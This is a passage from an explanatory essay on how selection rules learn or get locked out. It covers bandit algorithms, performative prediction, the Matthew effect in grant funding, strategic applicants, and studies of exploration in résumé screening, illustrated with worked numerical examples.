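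An option's record can become so bad that no individual has a personal reason to try it. Suppose each programme officer makes three awards, one after another, and begins by treating every success rate as equally likely. If the first eight unfamiliar projects had all failed, the officer's estimate for them would be 1/10. Two successes in a row would raise it only to 3/12, or 25%, which is still below the 30% for familiar projects. Nothing the officer could learn from the first two awards would change the third, so the officer has no personal reason to try an unfamiliar project. The next officer faces the same record and makes the same decision. If the true success rate for unfamiliar projects were 40%, the first eight would still all fail about 1.7% of the time.

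There are exceptions. If results are certain rather than random and people need just one good result out of two, the first person tries both options, and everyone then knows which ones work. If people can't skip a choice and care only about having at least one success, anyone who succeeds on the first try has nothing more to gain and so may try the other option. Banihashem and colleagues also prove only a lower bound on the probability of failure. That bound falls exponentially as each person makes more choices, but how the real probability changes is an open question. Longer terms for programme officers might therefore help quite a lot, but the proof gives no reason to expect them to solve the problem.

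### When the greedy rule learns anyway

So far, familiar projects have given the funder no information about unfamiliar ones. A selection model can do better than that, because it scores candidates by features they have in common. Suppose a candidate's expected success is a weighted sum of its features,

β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d,

with the same unknown weights for everybody. The result of any selected candidate then says something about the weights, and so about candidates who were never selected. Whether the greedy rule learns the weights depends on how much the features vary among those it selects.

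Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, found that a little random variation in candidates' features can be enough to keep the greedy rule from getting stuck. They let an adversary choose the features in every round to make learning as hard as possible, then added a small random amount to each feature. With one set of weights for everybody, the greedy rule learned without any starting data. Ignoring logarithmic terms, its regret after T rounds was at most proportional to √(Td)/σ², where d is the number of features and σ is the size of the random variation. Halving σ therefore makes the bound four times as large. For a fixed σ, the bound on average regret per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples, so the rule ends up choosing almost as well as if it knew the weights.

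The result changes if each option has its own weights. The greedy rule then needs a "warm start", meaning some early trials of every option. A fairly small number can be enough, because the number needed doesn't increase with T. Kannan and colleagues constructed simple cases in which the greedy rule, given too little starting data, has a constant probability of regret that grows in proportion to T, even with the random variation.

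*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) studies problems such as a doctor choosing between two treatments for each new patient. Its condition, *covariate diversity*, requires that however patients are split by a weighted score, the features of those on each side still vary in every direction. Each treatment then goes to a varied group of patients, even if the current estimates are wrong. With two treatments, the greedy rule's regret grows only logarithmically under this condition, which is as good as any algorithm can do. Without the condition, the rule sometimes finds the best policy and sometimes never does.

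A doctor may not know in advance which of these will happen. Bastani and colleagues therefore designed Greedy-First, a procedure that starts with the greedy rule and switches to an exploring algorithm only if the rule's estimates are not improving as fast as they should. This seems sensible where experiments on people are hard to justify, since patients get an apparently worse treatment only after there is evidence that the greedy rule is failing.

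Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits*, proved the stronger result that when candidates share one set of weights and their features vary randomly, the greedy rule does almost as well as the best possible algorithm, averaged over the chooser's initial uncertainty. The greedy rule collects enough information to simulate any other algorithm, only more slowly. After t rounds, it has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after t/Y rounds, for some factor Y. The researchers warn that the guarantee gets worse when the random variation is very small.

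Bastani and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Bietti and others that compared algorithms on 524 public datasets from fields including medicine, language and sensors. The greedy rule had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of them. This is strong evidence that exploring algorithms often explore more than they need to, but weaker evidence about grant applications or film scripts, where there are fewer candidates and results take years.

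### What this asks of a pool of applicants

These results depend on variation among the candidates an institution selects, not just among those who apply. A company may get applications from two hundred universities, but if its model ranks graduates of the same five highest each year, its data on new hires will cover only those five. Inconsistent human screeners may add some variation by accident.

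The features must also vary separately. In real applications they tend to occur together, as when a certain university goes with certain internships and referrals. Some features are also absent from the selected group. Slivkins and colleagues construct a case in which one option has a feature that none of the others share. Results from the others then provide no information about that feature's weight, and under a few further conditions a decoy exists. Unfamiliar projects are in this position if none of the funder's familiar projects uses any part of the new method.

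Even where features do vary, learning may take longer than an institution can wait. Suppose a project's chance of success is 0.30 + 0.10x, where x is 0 for an entirely familiar method and 1 for an entirely unfamiliar one. To distinguish the 0.10 effect from zero, a funder needs to estimate it with a standard error of about 0.05. That takes about 1,000 awards if they are spread evenly across the whole range of x, but about 25,000 if they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. At ten awards a year, 25,000 would take 2,500 years. Small variations can be enough for a website with a million visitors a day, but a research funder makes too few awards to rely on them. It could estimate the success rate of entirely unfamiliar projects just as precisely by making about 100 awards to them.

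The pattern also has to be simple, so that what holds between 0 and 0.2 still holds near 1. Slivkins and colleagues conclude that always choosing the best-looking option seems to work only when the candidates are varied and a formula of fixed shape carries over to distant cases. When they replaced the weighted sum with the weaker assumption that similar candidates have similar prospects, decoys were common again. An employer that fills thousands of similar posts may come reasonably close to meeting these conditions, but a studio that chooses a dozen films a year almost certainly does not.

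### How exploring algorithms choose

An institution that can't count on varied candidates has to explore on purpose. The simplest method is random choice at a fixed rate, which computer scientists call *ε-greedy*. With a small probability ε the chooser picks an option at random, and otherwise follows the greedy rule. (Institutions can do something similar with reserved places or lotteries.)

If the funder sets ε at 10% and picks evenly between the two types, about one unfamiliar project gets an award every two years. On average, the record for unfamiliar projects would reach 3 out of 10, the same as for familiar ones, after five more awards, or about ten years. From then on, the greedy part of the rule would increasingly favour the better option. But random choices continue at the same rate after the funder has learned everything useful, and it loses 0.05 successes a year through those that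 go to familiar projects. Regret still grows linearly, but at a twentieth of the rate for a funder in lock-out.

Reducing the exploration rate over time avoids this. *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* (Francetich and Kreps, 2019) uses hiring as an example of a bandit problem and describes a rule that explores with probability 1/(t + 1) in round t. The rule explores only seven or eight times on average over a thousand rounds, but it never stops entirely, so someone following it eventually learns the truth.

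Unlike random choice at a set rate, *Thompson sampling*, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, takes account of how promising and how uncertain each option is. For each option, the chooser uses the record so far to work out how likely each possible success rate is, then draws one rate at random from these probabilities. The chooser picks the option with the higher draw, so the probability of choosing an option equals the probability that it is the best one.

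If the funder starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, a record of 1 out of 5 leaves about a 42% chance that unfamiliar projects are better than familiar ones, and the funder would give them about four of the next ten awards. If they had still succeeded only 20% of the time after a hundred awards, that chance would be about 3%, and the funder would hardly support them any more, so exploration decreases automatically as uncertainty falls.

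*Upper confidence bound* methods need no random draws. They add an *exploration bonus* to each option's estimate, an amount that is larger when the estimate is more uncertain, and choose the option with the highest total. A simple bonus is one standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n the number of trials:

| | Record | Estimate | Standard error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
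| Familiar projects | 60 of 200 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Unfamiliar projects | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The ranking reverses, and the funder gives its next awards to unfamiliar projects. If it makes ten of these awards before seeing any results and four succeed, the record becomes 5 out of 15, the total rises to 0.45, and the funder keeps choosing unfamiliar projects. If unfamiliar projects are really worse and only two of the ten succeed, the record becomes 3 out of 15 and the total is 0.30. The funder then returns to familiar projects, having lost about one success by testing the unfamiliar ones.

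A bonus of one standard error does not fully prevent lock-out. Even with a true success rate of 40%, there is a 17% chance of two or fewer successes in those ten awards, which would put the funder back in lock-out. The formula also fails after 0 successes out of 5, because the standard error is then zero and the unluckiest option gets no bonus.

A common alternative is a bonus of √(2 log t / n), where t is the total number of choices so far. Since t keeps growing, the chooser will always eventually retry a neglected option. But the bonus can be very large. After 205 awards, it would add 1.46 to the estimate for unfamiliar projects, which is more than any possible success rate, and 0.23 to the estimate for familiar ones.

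That much exploration suits a chooser with unlimited time. Thompson sampling and upper confidence bounds usually have the lowest regret when researchers compare algorithms over a very long run. But in simulations by Francetich and Kreps, where earlier successes count for more than later ones, as they do for most firms, both methods could do worse than simpler rules that compare what the chooser gives up for each experiment with what it still has time to gain from it.

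## When a forecast changes the outcome it predicts

So far, the success rates of familiar and unfamiliar projects have been fixed, whether or not the funder learned them. But acting on a forecast can change the result. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) used this example to introduce a general theory of *performative prediction*, in which using a model changes the outcomes or the population it predicts. A forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If drivers hear that a road will be jammed and go another way, the road may stay clear.

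Standard machine learning fits a model to a fixed distribution of features and outcomes, but Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution that a model with parameters θ *induces* when an institution acts on its predictions. For a film studio, D(θ) would cover the scripts writers send in and the revenue of the finished films. Both could change if the studio used a different model to set its budgets.

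Institutions usually respond to changing data by retraining. Each new model is the one with the lowest average error, or loss, on the data that the previous model induced:

θ(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θ(t)).

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a two-step loop in which an institution fits a model and then shifts the data by using the model.

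### Stable models and best models

A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it induces gives back the same model. The *best* model has the lowest average loss on the data it induces. A stable model fits its own data as well as possible, but it may not be the best model, because another might induce data that are easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with biased coins. Each coin has a feature X, which is either +1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the feature's real effect and ε is the strength of the prediction's feedback. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), while the best model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

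Suppose the coins are research proposals, heads means success, μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.25. Without feedback, 60% of proposals with X = +1 would succeed. The stable model predicts 63.3% for them, and 63.3% succeed. The best model predicts 70%, but only 65% succeed. Although it is overconfident, its average squared error is slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232) because its exaggerated predictions push proposals with X = +1 further towards success and those with X = −1 further towards failure, and outcomes closer to certainty are easier to predict.

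Here, the "best" model means only the most accurate one. Proposals with X = −1 would succeed 40% of the time without feedback, but only 35% of the time under the best model. An institution that aims only for accurate predictions can get them partly by making unpromising proposals do worse.

### When retraining forgets its starting point

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining leads to a single stable model if

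ε × β / γ < 1.

- ε is the *sensitivity*: how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The researchers measure the movement by the smallest average distance that cases would have to shift to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the *smoothness* of the loss. It limits how much a change in the data can alter the slope of the loss, and so how strongly new data can pull the model in another direction.
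- γ is the *strong convexity* of the loss: how sharply it curves upward on either side of its lowest point. The sharper the curve, the less a given pull moves the retrained model.

If an institution retrains once from each of two starting models, the resulting models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the originals. When that factor is below 1, the gap shrinks with every round, and repeated retraining approaches the same model from either start. If the feedback is weak and the loss function is suitable, any stable model is also close to the best one.

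Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below ½, and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 1 leads to an outcome of 0, so the retrained forecast is 0. That leads to an outcome of 1, and the forecast alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Traffic forecasts could behave like this if every driver followed them.

### A studio whose marketing follows its forecasts

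Suppose a studio spends more on marketing the films its model rates highly. In millions of dollars, each film earns

revenue = 20 + half the forecast.

All types of film are equally good, but the model starts with different forecasts for them. After that, each year's forecast for a type is whatever that type earned the year before.

| First forecast | Revenue in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Final forecast | Final forecast if the studio makes nothing forecast below 30 |
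|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 40 | 10 |
| 25 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 38.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 35 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 40 | 40 |
| 80 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 40 |

If the studio makes every type, each forecast's distance from 40 halves every year, so all the forecasts approach 40. This agrees with the theorem. The sensitivity is ½, and β and γ are both 2 for squared error, so the factor is ½ × 2/2, or ½.

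Feedback this mild can't lock out a type of film by itself, though it does exaggerate real differences. A type that earned 15 plus half its forecast would settle at 30, so a difference of 5 would become 10. With much stronger feedback, a low first forecast could keep a type's revenue low. If revenue were 1.25 times the forecast minus 10, a forecast of 40 would come true. But a type first forecast at 36 would earn 35, then 33.75, and keep falling, while one first forecast at 44 would keep rising.

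The last column of the table adds a cut-off. The type that starts at 35 still reaches 40. The studio never makes the type that starts at 25, so the model has no revenue to retrain on and its forecast stays at 25. One such film would have earned 32.5, enough to put the type above the cut-off the next year, and the forecast would then have reached 40 like the others. With mild feedback alone, the final forecast doesn't depend on the starting one, but it can when outcomes are also missing.

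The convergence theorem assumes that the institution sees everyone's outcome after each round. Valdrighi and colleagues note that later work has typically assumed this too. Their proof about two kinds of applicant, described earlier, shows that the theorem's guarantee can fail under selective labels. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which the sample an institution sees fulfils its predictions while the wider population does the opposite. In the studio's milder case, finished films earn almost exactly what it forecast, but the types of film it rejects would earn more than it thinks.

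Feedback can also spoil an experiment. Suppose the cut-off is 35 and the studio makes one trial film of the type with a forecast of 25. The film earns 32.5, because it gets only the marketing that goes with that forecast. The studio would conclude it was right to reject the type, although the film would have earned 40 with the marketing that successful types receive. To test an unfamiliar candidate fairly, an institution has to support it as well as it would a familiar one.

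A studio could measure the feedback by deliberately changing some forecasts. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, developed a test that gives groups of cases different predictions and checks whether their outcomes differ. It detected feedback in many settings, but in others there were too few altered predictions to tell, and a film studio would probably have too few as well. In the example, raising a forecast by $10 million raises revenue by $5 million. If the revenues of similar films had a standard deviation of $50 million, the studio would need about 1,570 films in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that $5 million difference at the usual 5% significance level.

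### Researchers on either side of a funding line

Selection gives winners resources, such as marketing, that help them succeed. In real cases, it is hard to tell this effect from good judgement, because the winners might have done well anyway.

Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, got around the problem with records from a Dutch programme that gives recent PhDs grants of €250,000. ("Matthew effect" is the sociologist Robert Merton's term for recognition going to those who already have it.) The programme ranks applicants by review score and funds everyone above a strict line. People just above and just below the line have nearly identical scores, so it is close to chance which side they land on. Bol and colleagues compared applicants one or two places above the line with those one or two places below it:

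| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. But publications and citations did not jump at the funding cutoff, so the first grant did not seem to have made the winners' research more productive or influential.

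Some of the gap arose because narrow losers chose to apply for mid-career grants less often than narrow winners did. Among those who applied, about 44% of narrow winners succeeded (26/59), compared with 25% of narrow losers (10/40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10%. This estimate is rough because people who apply again may differ from those who don't.

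If a selection model is trained on such a history to predict who wins later grants, an earlier grant will look like a strong sign of promise. The model's predictions would be accurate, even though for applicants near the funding cutoff, the award itself caused the difference in later success. The Dutch data show no sign of this feedback when success is measured by citations.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the comparison with 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26% of early-career winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of losers. Near the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, which suggests that most of the overall gap reflected differences that existed before the award. They estimated about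 a 9% chance that winning near the cutoff made no difference or did harm.

In a fuller analysis of applicants at every distance from the line, Traag and colleagues found that the effect came mainly from winners being more likely to apply again. An average winner had a 36% chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29% for a similar loser. Winning did not reliably raise later review scores. These figures could overstate the effect, because the researchers could only see applications to the same funder, and losers may have been more likely to look for money elsewhere.

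British evidence also suggests that early awards lead to more funding but not, in general, to more influential research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied 814 finalists in early-career funding competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council. After weighting the data to balance recorded differences between winners and losers, it found that winners later had more research income but no more publications or citations overall. However, women who won received more citations than women who lost, while there was no such difference among men. The funding may therefore have improved some people's research.

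### Can a near miss help?

In 2019, Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang reported that losing narrowly might improve a scientist's work. They compared junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A near miss predicted a more than 10% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system, but those who stayed did better than the narrow winners. Over the next five years, 16.1% of their papers were among the most-cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers.

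The near-miss group might have done better because failure spurred its members on, or because the weaker ones left. To test the second explanation, Wang, Jones and Wang removed the least successful narrow winners until the same share of each group remained, and the near-miss group still did better.

Traag and colleagues think this correction is too weak. If losers reapply only when their recent papers have done well, while winners reapply regardless, the losers who come back will look better than the winners even if losing helped nobody. In their own data, near-miss applicants who reapplied had higher citation rates in the period between the two applications. But among everyone near the line, whether or not they reapplied, there was no clear difference. One of the peer reviewers pointed out that the setback effect seemed to come from one of the six funders, the Austrian Science Fund. The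 evidence that rejection drives researchers away is much stronger than the evidence that it improves those who stay.

If rejection drives people away, it could make a wrong forecast come true. If the researchers with the best unfamiliar ideas gave up first, the true success rate of unfamiliar projects might fall from 40% to the funder's estimate of 20%. If the funder waited ten years to test a few of these projects, the results would match its estimate, and it wouldn't learn that an earlier test would have contradicted it. But the grant studies don't show that this happens. If Traag and colleagues are right about who comes back, the rejected applicants who leave tend to have weaker citation records.

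### Applicants who adapt to the model

Applicants who stay may change themselves to resemble past winners. Computer scientists call this *strategic classification*, and Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of performative prediction. An applicant with features x chooses new features x′ to maximize

u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

which is the benefit of looking better to the model minus the cost of the change. In the basic version, the applicant's real prospects stay the same. A borrower might close a credit line to look safer, for example, without becoming any more likely to repay. If a small change in the model leads to only a small change in how applicants present themselves, the theorem still applies and retraining converges.

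Real applicants usually have to guess what a model rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, which found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expect an AI to assess them. In one study, 278 freelancers applied for an event-planning job. On a scale from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 4.41 on average, compared with 4.02 for those who expected a human. The researchers could not guarantee random assignment in that study, but controlled experiments gave the same result.

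In one experiment, participants averaged 5.42 on a measure of analytical thinking when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one. People also rated themselves lower on creativity and risk-taking when they expected an AI, which could make it harder for an employer to find unusual candidates. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the shift towards analytical answers but did not eliminate it. When the researchers asked people to consider why their expectations about the AI might be wrong, the shift disappeared.

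Grant proposals may also be becoming more similar to work that funders have already supported. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied proposals and awards at the NIH and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). They estimated from the wording how much a language model had contributed to each abstract, and measured how closely the abstract resembled work the same agency had funded the year before. Proposals that relied more on a language model tended to be closer to recently funded work. Going from low to high use was associated with a drop in an award's distinctiveness ranking of about 5 percentile points at the NSF and 4 at the NIH. Higher use was also associated with a chance of funding about 4 percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no detectable difference at the NSF.

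The change seems to go beyond style. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the new versions were about as distinctive as the originals. But the link between the change and language model use is a correlation, and researchers may use language models more for routine projects than for unusual ones.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports simulations of hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants whose résumé summaries came from the same language model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than applicants with human-written summaries. According to the paper, the dominant model's style could become entrenched in applicant pools over repeated rounds of hiring.

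The advantage may be smaller when employers have more information. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 writing models against nine screening models. When the screening models saw only cover letters, the most successful writing model scored 0.45 points above average on a ten-point scale. When they also saw CVs, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. Even so, in the worst pairing about two out of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of the writing model. The paper also cites a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, which found that AI writing had made applications much less informative and that employers hired high-ability workers 19% less often as a result.

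An institution can try to anticipate this behaviour. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) presents decision rules that account for how hard it is for people to change each kind of behaviour. In a large field experiment in Kenya, these rules worked better than standard ones.

Even with a rule that is hard to game, the funder can't see what applicants have left out. Suppose two of its ten awards go to unfamiliar projects that researchers have described as familiar. The funder is then exploring without knowing it, and it counts the results as evidence about familiar projects. If the disguised projects succeed 40% of the time and the other eight succeed 30% of the time, "familiar" projects will appear to succeed 32% of the time. The estimate for unfamiliar projects will still be 20%, so the next researcher with an unfamiliar idea will have even more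 reason to disguise it.

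## Hiring: résumé screening with and without exploration

Li and colleagues built two versions of the same résumé screener, one with an exploration bonus and one without, and ran both on a real company's records. The comparison provides unusually direct evidence of what the bonus changes.

The Fortune 500 company studied received about 200 applications per opening. Recruiters decided whom to interview from the online application alone. They interviewed about one applicant in twenty, and one in ten of those interviews led to a hire. Interviews took skilled employees away from other work, so the company had good reason to want better screening. Black and Hispanic applicants submitted 13% of the 88,666 applications but made up under 5% of hires.

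Both models started with data on the 2,617 people the company interviewed in 2016 and 2017. A regression estimated each new applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed. It was a modest predictor, ranking an interviewee who was hired above one who wasn't 64% of the time. The researchers then replayed the 39,947 applications from January 2018 to early 2019, letting each model choose as many interviewees as the recruiters had. After every 100 applications, they added the outcomes of each model's choices to its data and retrained it.

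The conventional model ranked applicants by their estimated chance alone, which is the greedy rule with regular retraining. The exploring model used an upper confidence bound, with the score

estimated chance of getting hired + 1.96 × distinctiveness.

Distinctiveness measures how far an applicant's features are from the average, and gives the most weight to features that hardly vary in the training data. Suppose the only feature were a theatre degree, and 26 of the 2,617 past interviewees had one. The exploration bonus would add about 38 percentage points to a theatre graduate's score. After interviews with another 100 theatre graduates, it would add about 17 points.

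The researchers did not tell the exploring model to favour any group, and Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger bonuses on average. Even so, the two models chose very different people:

| | Recruiters | Conventional model | Model with exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of interviewees who were women | 34% | 41% | 38% |
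| Share of interviewees eventually hired (estimated for the models) | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The exploring model's hiring yield was therefore five percentage points lower than the conventional model's. To make 200 hires, the company would need about 2,000 interviews if recruiters chose the interviewees, 625 with the conventional model and 741 with the exploring one. Exploring would add about 116 interviews, but the total would still be far lower than the company was used to.

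Even the exploring model's lower yield is uncertain. When Li and colleagues tracked both models' yields over time, the estimates were too noisy to show a statistically significant difference. The conventional model's yield seemed to decline while the exploring model's held steady, and by the end the two were essentially the same.

The exploring model selected nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews as the conventional model did. If these applicants had done badly in interviews, their share of those selected should have fallen over the period, but it did not. This suggests that the conventional model was rejecting many applicants whom the company would have hired.

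Two variations help show where the gains came from. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's data, the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees fell to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the yield fell only slightly. When they gave the conventional model a quota that matched interviewees to the applicant pool, its yield dropped to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applications, so the model had to choose about one Black or Hispanic applicant per batch, whether the batch contained several strong ones or none. A quota over a longer period might have lowered the yield less.

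### Estimating the missing interviews

The company recorded demographics for every applicant, so the figures on race and gender are simple counts. The yields are harder to estimate because recruiters never interviewed most of the people the models chose. Li and colleagues dealt with the missing outcomes in three ways.

One comparison used only applicants who got an interview. The researchers trained a separate model to imitate the recruiters, then compared its ranking of the interviewees with those of the conventional and exploring models. The company had hired 17% of the interviewees whom only the conventional model ranked in its top half, and 7% of those whom only the imitation model did. The exploring model did about as well against the imitation model. But recruiters may be most useful for weeding out hopeless applicants before the interview, and this comparison doesn't measure that.

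The 32% and 27% in the table come from reweighting interviewees by their chance of selection, as described earlier. The conditions this method requires seem to hold reasonably well here. None of the applicants the models chose had a near-zero estimated chance of getting an interview from the recruiters, and recruiters generally saw little beyond the recorded information and no cover letters.

The researchers also compared strict and lenient recruiters. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and a recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the applicants strict recruiters passed should have done better in interviews. They didn't, which supports the reweighting.

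Li and colleagues then examined borderline applicants, who would get an interview from a lenient recruiter but not from a strict one. The company would hire an estimated 8.5% of those with above-median scores from the exploring model, and 6.3% of those with below-median scores. For the conventional model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both differences are in the expected direction but within the margin of error. The same test gives much firmer evidence that Black and Hispanic applicants lose from the conventional model. They made up 4.5% of the borderline applicants it scored highly and 13.9% of those it scored poorly.

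So the case that both models beat the recruiters is fairly strong, but the exact size of the improvement depends mostly on the reweighting.

### Success meant getting hired

None of these methods can show whether the models selected better workers. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had a performance rating. Among these hires, those whom recruiters would have been keenest to interview were less likely to get a top rating, while the models' scores were weakly, and mostly positively, correlated with performance. The ratings give no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired in order to find better employees, but the sample is tiny and far from random.

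This also limits what the exploring model could discover. If interviewers undervalued unusual people, the model would learn from the rejections that unusual people were poor prospects. Interviewing more of them corrects a recruiter's mistakes about who will pass the interview, but it doesn't correct the interviewers' own misjudgments.

Another limitation is that the study used old records, so the models could update only on applicants whom the company had interviewed. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that selects 50 theatre majors for interviews when recruiters had interviewed only five. The model learns from only those five, so its estimates stay uncertain for longer and it explores more than it would in live use. If recruiters had picked the best five, the model would also overestimate the rest.

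The researchers saw no evidence that either model learned during the 16 months. The real data show that exploration reached different people with a modest downside, but not that its discoveries improved the company's later choices.

To let the models learn from everyone they selected, Li and colleagues had to use simulations that kept the real applicants' features but invented the outcomes. In one simulation, Black applicants' chance of getting hired rose steadily through 2018 until every new Black applicant would have succeeded, while everyone else's chances stayed the same.

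The exploring model began by selecting more Black applicants for interviews than its estimates alone would have justified. Because those applicants did well, its estimates for Black applicants rose, and by the end it selected almost nobody else. The conventional model's estimates eventually rose too, but much more slowly, because it selected so few Black applicants. When the researchers instead improved the prospects of White or Asian applicants, the conventional model learned quickly, since it already selected plenty of them.

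The exploring model also adjusted when Black or Hispanic applicants' prospects got worse. It cut their share of interviews but kept selecting a few, so it could detect later changes.

In these simulations, the conventional model learned slowly but did not lock Black applicants out permanently. It kept selecting some of them, so it kept getting a little data about them. The simulated improvement was also enormous, and an ordinary one would be much easier to miss.

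### What inconsistent recruiters contribute

Recruiters do badly in these comparisons. *A Brave New World of Hiring* also reports a natural field experiment in which an AI assessment predicted applicants' later success in the labour market substantially better than human recruiters did. An employer that went back to human screening to preserve exploration could therefore give up a lot of predictive accuracy.

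Even bad decisions can produce useful data. Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, argues that inconsistent recruiters explore by accident. A recruiter who usually rejects graduates of little-known colleges may accept one when in a good mood, or the résumé may happen to go to a more sympathetic colleague. The company then sees how that candidate does and can train a model on the result, even if the recruiter learns nothing from it.

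An example based on Cowgill's theory, with made-up numbers, shows how inconsistent a recruiter's choices might need to be for a model to learn from them. The recruiter repeatedly chooses whether to interview a conventional candidate, who would pass 20% of the time, or an unusual one, who would pass 40% of the time. The recruiter is biased towards conventional candidates but sometimes picks the unusual one for no good reason. An engineer then trains a model to predict job offers, counting everyone who wasn't interviewed as a failure.

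| | Recruiter picks the unusual candidate 25% of the time | Recruiter picks the unusual candidate 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded success of unusual candidates | 10% | 16% |
| Recorded success of conventional candidates | 15% | 12% |
| Model's choice, every time | Conventional | Unusual |
| Interview pass rate with the recruiter | 25% | 28% |
| Interview pass rate with the model | 20% | 40% |

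If the recruiter picks the unusual candidate less than a third of the time, the model adopts the recruiter's bias and applies it without exception, which is worse than leaving the recruiter in charge. Above a third, the model learns to prefer the better candidates. A model trained only on people who got interviews, like those of Li and colleagues, would compare the two groups' success rates, 40% and 20%. It could learn the right answer from far fewer interviews with unusual candidates, but it would still need some.

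The theory also implies that a model's close fit to past decisions can be a bad sign, because easily predicted decisions may come from recruiters who were too consistent for the model to learn anything new from them. For the same reason, Cowgill (2019) suggests in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* that experts' decisions may make poor training data if the experts are too consistent.

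### A coin toss for 800 applicants

Cowgill tested a screening algorithm at a large company that was hiring software engineers. Its training data covered four years of applications and counted applicants who were not interviewed as failures, as in the example. Out of about 40,000 new applicants, the algorithm gave roughly 800 at least a 10% chance of a job offer. Half of these, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the other half went through ordinary screening. The interviewers did not know about the experiment.

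Recruiters would have interviewed about half of the 800 anyway, and some applicants withdrew. The experiment is most useful for what it shows about the remaining 30% or so, whom the algorithm selected and recruiters would have rejected. When interviewed, 37% of them passed. They were 14% more likely to pass and get an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters selected, and 18% more likely to accept an offer. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, though Cowgill measured productivity crudely, by the amount of code they added and deleted.

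The gains came from non-traditional candidates, such as people from less prestigious colleges and those with no referral or previous work experience. Cowgill says the effects were strongest for candidates whom recruiters had rarely chosen but judged inconsistently, as the theory predicts. This is the key evidence for accidental exploration, but it is hard to assess because the claim appears in the introduction of a draft whose section on the role of noise is still blank.

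Cowgill's algorithm had no exploration bonus, yet it helped non-traditional candidates, including racial minorities, while the conventional model in the other study cut interviews of Black and Hispanic applicants by more than half. One likely reason for the difference is that Cowgill's experiment gave interviews to some people whom recruiters would have rejected, but never took an interview away because of a low score. The two companies' recruiters may also have differed in how consistently they rejected unusual applicants.

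### When recruiters start to agree with the model

Accidental exploration depends on people making their own decisions, and Cowgill's experiment shows how quickly they can stop doing so. Recruiters who judged candidates without knowing that the algorithm had chosen them agreed with 60% of its choices, excluding applicants who withdrew. Recruiters who knew that the algorithm had chosen a candidate agreed 85% of the time, although nobody had told them how it worked or how well it performed.

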